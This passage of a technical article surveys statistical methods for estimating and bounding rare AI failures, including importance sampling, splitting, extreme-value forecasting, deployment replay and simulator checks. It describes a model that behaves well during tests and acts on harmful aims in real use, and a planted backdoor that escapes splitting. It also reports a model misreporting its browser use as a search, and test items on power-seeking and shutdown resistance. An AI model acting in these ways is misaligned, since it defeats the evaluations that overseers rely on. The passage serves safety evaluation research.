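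Suppose the model outputs the token only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme in 1 of 1,000 inputs. In the sample, about 66 inputs have an extreme first part and about 66 have an extreme second part. Combining them gives an estimate of about 1 in a million, even if no single input has both. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent. If they tend to be extreme together and the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the estimate is ten times too low. There is then a 52% chance that no input in the sample has both parts extreme, in which case the sample would not reveal the error.

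In the experiments, both search methods were more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The bell curve was the least accurate, barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The experiments used small models and very simple events. A developer worried about one particular token could block it, but the failures that matter in practice usually involve whole replies or sequences of actions.

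### Estimates that need no failing example

Wu and Hilton kept working on activation extrapolation, despite its worse results, because they had a broader aim. They work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make powerful AI systems safe. The center's paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. A red team might search for years without finding an input that leads to such a suggestion, but one might still appear in billions of later uses.

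The model might also behave well on purpose during tests. The Center considers a system with harmful aims that tries to recognise tests and acts on those aims only when it believes the situation is real. Such a system would probably make occasional mistakes, but perhaps so rarely that no search would find one.

Wu and Hilton give an example in which an output's probability is easy to estimate even though finding an input that produces it is impractical. The function SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string, but the outputs look random, so the probability of any particular string is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

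The Center hopes to find similar reasoning for neural networks. In its example, a detector calls an action catastrophic if 20 internal features are all large at once. If each feature is large on 1 of 100 inputs, and the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are large is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Testers can measure each feature's probability without seeing a catastrophe.

The estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ is so low almost entirely because it assumes the 20 features are independent. If they were always large together, the probability would be 1 in 100. Testers would notice such a strong connection at once. They would not notice one that appears on only 1 in a billion inputs, but it would still make the estimate much too low. A model that hides harmful behaviour might have this kind of connection.

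Testers can account for some of these connections by following the whole distribution through the network. They start with a simple description of the inputs, such as a multivariate bell curve, which records the average of each number and how each pair varies together. They then calculate the bell curve that best describes the next layer's activations, and repeat this until they reach the output. Each curve is approximate, so errors can build up across layers, and a bell curve may describe typical activations well but miss the extreme ones.

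The Center argues that an estimate need not be precise to be useful. A system that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe would cause one far more often than a system that could do so only by accident, so even a rough estimate might distinguish the two. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate. If the estimate comes from a search, this amounts to training on the failures the search finds, but an estimate from activations might help prevent failures that nobody has found. These are reasons to do the research, but at the time of writing, the Center's methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments.

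### Scoring the estimates

Whether one method beats another depends on how researchers score mistakes. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, so an estimate that is ten times too high has the same loss whether the true probability is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion. The loss is greater for low estimates than for high ones, at 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinity for an estimate of zero.

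Search methods often return an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted formula that, among other things, added a small constant. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which testers are trying to find. A method may therefore look better in the experiment than it would in use.

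Their alternative is a family of losses that stay finite at zero. A parameter sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. Every loss in the family is proper, meaning a forecaster can't expect to gain by reporting anything other than their honest estimate.

Which method performs best depends on how errors are penalised. Parulekar and Liu compared their new splitting-based method with Quadratic Logit Decomposition. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method was better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a system might prefer such a method, since an underestimate could lead them to release a dangerous one. But a tendency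 to overestimate is not an upper confidence bound, because it can disappear on another model or kind of failure.

### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, which requires a graded severity score. Suppose the airline's judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 by how close it comes to a false promise, and a score of 100 is a failure. The testers draw 1,000 prompts and find that the top 100 replies score at least 20. They keep the prompts behind those 100 replies and make small random changes to them, accepting a changed prompt only if its reply still scores at least 20. This produces a new set of 1,000 prompts that approximate a random sample of all prompts whose replies score at least 20. The top 100 replies in this set might score at least 45, which becomes the threshold for the next round.

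If they reach a score of 100 after five levels, each with a probability of 0.1, the estimated failure rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001.

At each level, 1,000 independent samples estimate a probability of 0.1 with a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The squared errors add up to 0.045 over five levels, so the final estimate has a relative error of about 21%. The testers need about 4,600 runs because they reuse 100 prompts at each level after the first. Direct sampling would take about 2.2 million runs to reach the same accuracy.

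The changed prompts resemble the ones they came from, so they are not independent. If the samples at the last four levels are equivalent to a quarter as many independent samples, the error rises to about 39%. Splitting would still need far fewer samples than direct sampling.

A more serious problem is that the method in effect assumes the severity score rises gradually on the way to a failure, and some failures may give no such warning. An assistant with a planted backdoor might score 0 on every prompt without the secret phrase and 100 on every prompt with it. The testers discard prompts with low scores at the first level, and small changes to the rest are unlikely to produce the phrase. Their estimate would then omit the backdoor, and the 21% error would not account for it.

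Parulekar and Liu's method applies splitting to activations instead of prompts. Activations are continuous, so the method can easily make small changes to them and use gradients to choose those changes. It therefore avoids many of the zero estimates that come from searching over text. But it samples from a smooth distribution fitted to the model's activations, and if the tails of that distribution are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. A set of activations that produces the rare token may also correspond to no actual input.

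### Twenty thousand tokens

Text is harder to change slightly, because replacing one word can make a natural message unnatural. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this problem by choosing a distribution that suits the method. Their system, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers from bell curves. A fixed formula turns these into 40 positions in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate, where each token in the vocabulary has a position. RareTrap takes the token nearest to each of the 40 positions and sends the resulting text to the model under test. Adjusting the 200 numbers slightly gives a related prompt and leaves the distribution unchanged.

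One study examined answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Both failures waste computing power and have a natural severity score. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the first level was 878 tokens, which the top tenth of answers reached. The next two levels were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the answers at the last level reached 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer that long was 0.000335, from 3,700 runs. If the samples were independent, direct sampling would need about 100,000 runs for the same accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts.

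Many of the failures were common. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, at least 20 of the first 200 answers reached the limit, so splitting was unnecessary. With the same surrogate, the estimated probability of an overlong answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

The choice of surrogate mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote overlong answers 54.5% of the time when the prompts were built from its own embeddings, but 0.93% of the time when they came from a small Qwen model. Both estimates can be correct because the two surrogates produce different prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The prompts are strings of tokens chosen by geometry, unlike what customers usually write, and Amazon's service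 blocked 73% of them before Claude could answer.

Comparing models only requires testing each one on the same distribution. The researchers also checked four of their estimates against direct sampling. In each case, the average of five runs lay within the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. They make no claim about accuracy for events too rare to check this way.

### Failures that depend on a single number

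A distribution can also come from templates. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They wanted to measure reliability at the level of "five nines", a 99.999% success rate, without the millions of runs that direct sampling needs.

Failures clustered around particular values in the prompts. In one problem, Jamie has 84 golf balls, of which 2/7 are blue. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 12 instead of 24, and the fraction 2/7 appeared in 82% of its failures on that template. On another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved an area of 35, because the model often got 35 × 43 wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 86% of the failures on a recipe problem occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water, which the model needlessly converted into teaspoons.

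Kim and colleagues exploit this pattern with the cross-entropy method, applied to names and numbers instead of steering settings. Each round makes the values found in failing versions more likely in the next. After ten rounds, the method draws mostly from the problem areas and corrects for this with importance weights. Between 10% and 50% of the draws still come from the original distribution. At 10%, no result can have a weight above 10, which rules out weights as extreme as those of the wrong deadlines.

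In the best case, Gemini on the template with areas, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than direct sampling for an equally narrow interval. Most of the reductions were below a factor of ten. The researchers counted failures by having each model answer a problem several times and taking the most common answer, and the reduction depended on the number of answers. In that best case, it was a factor of only 1.06 with four answers per problem, 2.75 with eight, and 156 with sixteen. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes nearly every time, which are easier to locate. A chat assistant normally sends its first answer, so its failures would include more of the occasional slips, and Kim and colleagues expect the method to help less in that setting.

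Models with near-perfect scores can still fail at different rates. On one template with sixteen answers per problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of the problems and Qwen on 0.061%.

The intervals are less reliable than exact bounds. They use a bell-curve approximation, and the researchers reported savings only for settings in which about 99% of repeated intervals contained the true rate. The researchers could check this because they had run the models on every version of each problem. Testers who use the method because they can't run every version would have no such check if the early rounds missed some kinds of failure.

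When a model had no failures in a million draws, Kim and colleagues went back to the exact binomial method, which gave an upper limit of 5.3 in a million. The limit is 5.3/n instead of 3/n because their 99% interval leaves only a 0.5% chance of error on the upper side.

### A bound from targeted sampling

Testers can get a guaranteed bound from targeted sampling if they reserve some of their tests for ordinary draws. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes such a method for simulated physical systems in its article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The testers first fit a statistical model to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies. They then draw some conditions from near that boundary and the rest from normal operation, reweight the results, and compute an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen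 confidence, such as 99.9%. In simulations of a car's cruise control and a drone, this method gave tighter bounds than direct sampling.

The bound stays valid even if the statistical model omits some failures, but in that case it can't be very low. Suppose half of all draws come from normal operation. Failures that the targeted draws miss will turn up only in that half, so showing that their rate is below θ takes about 6/θ draws, twice as many as direct sampling. The method saves runs by measuring the known failures more precisely. Its bound also assumes that the simulator resembles the real system and that the testers have described normal operation correctly.

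Engineers can often argue that a physical system's failures lie near a boundary, such as the point where distance becomes too short and speed too high. Nobody has a comparable account of where a language model fails on free text.

In the table, n is the number of independent prompts or labelled examples.

| Method | Access needed | Rarity reached | Bound or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Outputs | About 3/n | Bound |
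| Certain limits for each prompt, then a certificate | Token probabilities | About 1% of prompts when n = 300 | Bound |
| Conformal risk control | Outputs and an adjustable safeguard | About 1/n on average | Bound on the average over calibration sets |
| Search for failing inputs | Gradients and the probability of each input | 1 in a billion, in small models | Estimate |
| Activation extrapolation | Activations | 1 in a billion, in small models | Estimate |
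| Splitting on activations | Activations and gradients | 1 in a billion, in small models | Estimate |
| Splitting on generated prompts (RareTrap) | Outputs and a graded score | About 2 in 10,000 | Estimate |
| Learned sampling from templates | Outputs and a list of variable parts | About 1 in 10,000 | Estimate |
| Targeted sampling mixed with ordinary draws | Outputs and the probability of each input | No better than 3/n for unknown failures | Bound |

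## Forecasting deployment-scale failures from the largest observed risks

A thousand test prompts can all pass even if one has a failure probability p(x) of 1 in 10 billion and another has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues use differences in p(x) between prompts to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They measure p(x) for every test prompt, work out how the highest value grows with the number of prompts, and extrapolate to the number of prompts in the deployment. Measuring such small probabilities takes many samples per prompt, unless testers use a shortcut like importance sampling.

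A more direct approach is to run the model on prompts that resemble real use, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations. Eshra and colleagues note that when a behaviour is very rare, these simulations estimate its rate less precisely.

### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose a service will answer n prompts drawn from a distribution. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities.

The worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among the n prompts. It matters most to a company that expects people to find a prompt that sometimes works, share it and resubmit it.

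The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. A company needs it to judge how many users will ask something that the system routinely gets wrong.

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the system answers each of the n prompts once:

1 − Π (1 − p(xᵢ)), where the product runs over all n prompts.

The probability of at least one failure in n uses matters when a single failure would be unacceptable. Averaged over the random draw of prompts, it equals 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, so it depends only on the failure rate θ and the number of uses n.

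These measures can differ widely for the same system. If each of a million prompts has p(x) = 1/100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no prompt fails routinely, but the aggregate risk is 99.995%.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river records. Averages of many independent measurements usually follow a bell curve, and a similar result holds for maximums. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable shape as the sample grows, that shape must be one of three types, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull.

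The shape depends on the tail, meaning how quickly values become rarer as they get larger. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, describes the tail with a single number, ξ. When ξ is 0, the tail falls off roughly exponentially, so each equal step up makes values rarer by about the same factor, and the result is a Gumbel distribution. When ξ is positive, very large values are more common, and the result is a Fréchet distribution. When ξ is negative, the values have a hard upper limit, and the result is a Weibull distribution.

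### The forecast

Jones and colleagues convert each p(x) into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 37% has a score of about 0, and 99% has a score of 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a forecast of any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel-type tail, in which the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line for high scores:

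log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the highest of n prompts. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The equation printed in their paper has −b where this one has +b, and copying that error changes the result substantially. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), an independent test of the method, gives the correct sign.

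Suppose the airline's testers find that the worst of 100 prompts has p(x) = 0.000001 and the worst of 1,000 has p(x) = 0.0001. The scores are −2.626 and −2.220, so the line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For the worst of 10,000 prompts, the line gives a score of −1.815, or a probability of about 0.2%. For the worst of 100,000, it gives 1.7%. Each tenfold increase in prompts divides −log p by 1.5.

The double logarithm keeps the forecast p below 100%. A straight line through log p would instead make p grow a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in prompts, reaching 100% at 100,000 prompts and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

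Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores. With 1,000 test prompts, these scores range in rarity from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A forecast for 90,000 prompts therefore extrapolates a further ninetyfold from data that span a tenfold range.

They expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training. As a language model is trained, its average −log p on new text falls roughly as a power of the amount of training. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst prompt might fall as a power of n. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but it still has to be tested for each behaviour.

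### Tests on misuse and power-seeking

For the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts per question, each meant to get the answer from a model. The researchers then used three stand-ins for harm. The first was the probability that the model would produce a particular sentence containing the harmful information, and the second was the probability of an informative keyword in that sentence, given the words before it. A single run of the model is enough to calculate either. The third was the share of sampled answers that contained the keyword anywhere, which is closer to real harm but takes much more compute to measure.

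In the main worst-query test, the researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the particular sentence among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their method, which fits a line to the highest test scores, gave forecasts that were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

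The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 powers of ten for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 2,500. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. But they matter to a developer who relies on the forecast to rule out a rare failure.

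| Quantity in the misuse tests | Average error of the forecast, in powers of ten | Average error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The researchers tested behaviour frequency with the keyword because the probability of a whole sentence is rarely high enough to cross a threshold. For aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 prompts by reusing the 100,000 they had.

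A smaller experiment sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test prompt gave an average error of 0.47 powers of ten, a factor of 3. When a deployment prompt had a probability above 0.5 but no test prompt did, the forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 three quarters of the time. These deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, so the extrapolation was shorter than in the main test.

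The other experiments concerned ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, the model being tested answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. Here p(x) was the probability of choosing that option. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers would most want a forecast when no test prompt had reached 0.5, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

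### Predicting unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast with their 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and used them to predict the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test rewordings whose p(x) is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new ones exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of the test rewordings have p(x) above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new rewordings does too. The predictions agreed well with the remaining 70%.

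For any threshold τ above the highest value in the test set, F(τ) is 1, so this method predicts zero chance of exceeding it, however large n is. The random split also made the task easier. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a request fell outside the test set was only about 1 in 7,500, so the test set almost certainly included some wording of every request. Good predictions for new wordings of those requests don't show that the method would work for new requests.

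The experiment addresses a weakness in the work of Jones and colleagues, because its p(x) is the probability of any answer the judge labels harmful, rather than of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the extreme-value forecast. Parulekar and Liu suggest doing the same with theirs, but their experiments estimate how often random inputs produce a given token, whereas the forecast requires a separate p(x) for each prompt.

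### When the tail is not straight

The forecast assumes that the line continues far beyond the test data, and ten scores provide little evidence about whether it will. Zhou gives the standard error of ξ estimated from k tail values as approximately (1 + ξ)/√k. For ten values and ξ near 0, this is about 0.3, so the data can't reliably distinguish an exponential tail from a heavier one or one with an upper limit.

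The table shows how much this matters for the airline. All three curves pass through the same two observations, 0.0001% at 100 prompts and 0.01% at 1,000.

| Deployment prompts | Upper limit on scores (ξ = −0.3) | Straight line (ξ = 0) | Heavier tail (ξ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 44% |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 6.5% | 97% |

Zhou's own experiment shows that small samples can mislead. With 2,000 prompts, of which 100 counted as the tail, adding noise to a model's input appeared to raise ξ by 0.28, and the fitted curves passed a standard statistical test. The difference shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least about 1,570 tail values from each.

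The same study offers some support for a Gumbel tail. Estimates of ξ for the toxicity scores of four models were between −0.18 and 0, after a transformation that removes the upper limit of 1, as ψ does. However, these scores measure the toxicity of single answers, not the probability that a prompt leads to a failure.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for each of the eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the worst deployment size for each model, the median forecast was between 5 and 246 times too low, with no clear trend as models got larger.

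A test set of 44 is less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used. Its ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of the data, so many of them aren't extreme. Forecasts from larger test sets also had errors. On a similar score, with ten times as many deployment prompts as test prompts, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. This may be because the tail flattens out near an upper limit, but Schwarzer and Niekum could not confirm it.

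### Rare kinds of prompt and chance errors

A forecast can also fail because the test set lacks a rare, high-risk kind of prompt. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the airline's customers pastes in an old policy document, and the assistant then almost always makes a false promise. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. In that case, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary requests, and the line would predict a worst-query risk of 1.7% at 100,000 prompts. About ten of those 100,000 prompts would include the old document, so the true worst-query risk would be close to 100%.

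Fitting the line better would not help, because the scores of ordinary requests carry no information about the document. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself until forecasts from small sets of prompts match the worst results in larger ones. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. Their first attempt on the WildChat prompts made the models reply mostly with asterisks. A gentler version left the replies normal, improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and cut the overall squared error to about a third. The training needs scores from deployment-sized sets, so it can't fully replace large-scale testing.

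Even if the tail is straight, a line fitted to ten points tends to be too high. Least squares assumes that exactly 1 prompt in 1,001 reaches the highest of 1,000 scores, but the true fraction varies. This variation and the direction of the fit make the line rise too fast. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, with 100 times as many deployment prompts as test prompts, the average forecast equals the expected highest score of a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. This may partly explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low.

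Chance errors are larger than this bias. For a deployment about 20 times the size of the test set, the typical error has the same effect as misjudging the number of deployment prompts by a factor of 25. In the airline example, the line gives a forecast of 0.4% at 20,000 prompts, and an error of that size would change that to about 5% or 0.007%.

### Users who adapt

The forecast assumes that deployment prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test prompts. That distribution may change after release, and attackers learn from the replies. In the misuse experiments, the model that wrote the prompts never saw whether earlier ones had worked. A person who sees a partial answer can build on it, so 100,000 attempts by attackers may find much riskier prompts than 100,000 random draws would. If learning made each attempt equivalent to 100 random prompts, the line in the airline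 example would predict 16% instead of 1.7%.

### What an upper bound would need

The forecasts in the main misuse test were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper confidence bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. Testers could add a safety margin based on past errors, for example by raising a new forecast by the largest shortfall among 19 earlier forecasts with known outcomes. If the new case is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the chance that its shortfall is the largest of all 20 is 1 in 20, so the raised forecast is a valid 95% bound. But forecasts about dangerous chemicals on Claude models are hardly exchangeable with one about an airline's refund promises. For the airline forecast, testers would need 19 comparable behaviours, each with results at deployment scale.

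They can avoid this by assuming that the tail is exactly straight from the tenth-highest score upwards. For 1,000 test prompts and 100,000 deployment prompts, a 95% bound on the highest deployment score is then the tenth-highest test score plus about 15 times the average amount by which the nine higher scores exceed it. The forecast corresponds to a multiplier of about 7. In the airline example, the bound on the worst-query risk is about 37%, compared with the forecast of 1.7%. The bound is much higher because nine scores give only a rough estimate of the slope, and the effect of any error in the slope grows along the line. If the tail bends, 37% may be too low.

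Without an assumption about the tail, testers would need more test prompts than deployment prompts to be confident that their worst test prompt is at least as bad as anything in deployment. If m test prompts and n deployment prompts come from the same distribution, the highest p(x) among all m + n prompts is equally likely to belong to any of them, so it lies in the test set with probability m/(m + n). With 1,000 test prompts and 100,000 deployment prompts, that probability is about 1%. Raising it to 95% would require m to be 19 times n, or 1.9 million test prompts.

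The frequency of a behaviour is easier to bound. If testers measure p(x) accurately and find no value above 0.5 among 1,000 test prompts, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of all prompts have p(x) above 0.5. That still allows up to about 300 such prompts in 100,000.

The forecast can also help with decisions that don't require a bound. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack prompts on a fixed budget. They picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. They also suggest updating the forecast during deployment, when operators can measure p(x) on real prompts and check whether the highest values still follow the line.

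## When test conditions and failure labels do not match deployment

Every bound so far describes the inputs the testers drew and the labels the judge gave. Suppose the airline's testers have correctly bounded θ at 1 in 10,000 or less over their test distribution. If no input is more than c times as common in real use as in the tests, θ in real use is at most c in 10,000. If some real inputs never occur in the tests, there is no such c. For example, if a kind of request missing from the tests makes up 1% of traffic and fails every time, θ in real use is about a hundred times the bound.

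### Replaying past conversations

A company that already runs a service can take its test inputs from recent traffic. OpenAI published one such method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or writing hateful content. After the release, the same grader labels real traffic, which shows how well the simulation predicted the model's behaviour.

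The study used about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It left out business customers, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. The results therefore apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

Across three releases, the forecast rates differed from the observed ones by a factor of 1.75 on average. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while the deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses did so in 7. However, many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On the score the researchers had chosen beforehand, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same.

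The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much closer forecast.

Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 to find the cause of such errors. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay software. That difference explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

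Suppose the airline replays 300,000 conversations through a new model and finds no false promises. The failure rate over replayed conversations is then at most 1 in 100,000. If the replay understates false promises as badly as OpenAI's replay understated calculator hacking, the true rate could be as high as 21 in 100,000, or 2,100 false promises a day in a service with 10 million daily uses. Replaying more conversations would tighten the bound but would not correct this error.

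Replay is harder for agents, because the new model may call tools that the old one never called, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, then gave a judge model a real and a simulated session side by side and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulation, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of earlier tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

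Outsiders have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, which is better than chance but too weak to support a release decision on its own.

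OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of deployment simulation at behaviours that occur once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results to reach rarer failures, but this would introduce the difficulties of importance sampling.

### Several markets at once

Traffic can also change while the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

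If testers can describe the possible environments beforehand, they may be able to cover several with one set of tests. Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests depends on how far the environments overlap. They draw all tests from a single distribution q and reweight the results for each environment. For an environment with distribution p, the cost depends on

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(x) (p(x)/q(x) − 1)², summed over all inputs x.

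This is zero if p and q are the same, and large if p often produces inputs that q rarely does. Let V be the largest of these values over all environments, for the best possible choice of q. To estimate m failure rates to within ε, all correct together with probability 1 − δ, the testers need a number of tests proportional to

(1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε².

Suppose the airline operates in ten countries. In each country, 90% of requests come from a distribution shared by all ten, and 10% concern local rules that apply only there. Then 1 + V is about 1.5. If the countries had no requests in common, 1 + V would be 10. Wu and colleagues also prove that when environments don't overlap, no method can do much better than testing each one separately, even if the testers only want to know the highest failure rate.

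For rare failures, the airline can use a simpler argument. It draws 9/19 of its tests from common requests and 1/19 from each country's local requests. No request is then more than 1.9 times as frequent in any country as in this mix, so no country's failure rate can exceed 1.9 times the mix's failure rate. If the airline runs 5,700 tests and all pass, the failure rate for the mix is at most 3/5,700, so the rate in every country is at most 0.1%. Testing each country separately would take about 30,000 tests for the same bound.

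This works only for environments that testers can describe well enough to sample from. If the airline opens in an eleventh country whose local requests are unlike those in the first ten, 10% of the traffic there is untested.

### Checking a simulator against reality

Testers of self-driving cars often create conditions in a simulator and need to know how closely its failure rate matches the failure rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring this with Risk Estimation Fidelity. Testers estimate the failure rate from real runs and from simulated ones, and the simulator passes if the two estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − α.

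In one example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real runs (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated runs (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.88 points. The testers want a 95% probability that the real and simulated rates agree within 2 points. A normal distribution with that mean and standard error gives only 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated runs, with 102 near-misses in 4,000, raises the probability to 91%, still below the target. The simulator passes only after the testers improve it and find 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs.

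The testers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with an interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. They must widen this interval by 2 points on each side to allow for possible simulator error, which gives 0.69% to 4.98%. The 500 real runs alone give an interval from about 1.8% to 5.0%. The simulation therefore hardly lowers the upper limit, and the widened interval has a confidence level of 90% instead of 95%.

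Rare failures make the problem worse because the permitted difference between the simulated and real failure rates must be smaller than the failure rate being tested. About 300,000 real runs without a failure are needed to show, from failure counts alone, that a simulator understates the real rate by no more than 1 in 100,000. Those runs would bound the real rate at 1 in 100,000 even without the simulator. The bell-curve approximation also fails at such low rates, and Zhao and colleagues leave these cases to future work.

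### Models that recognise tests

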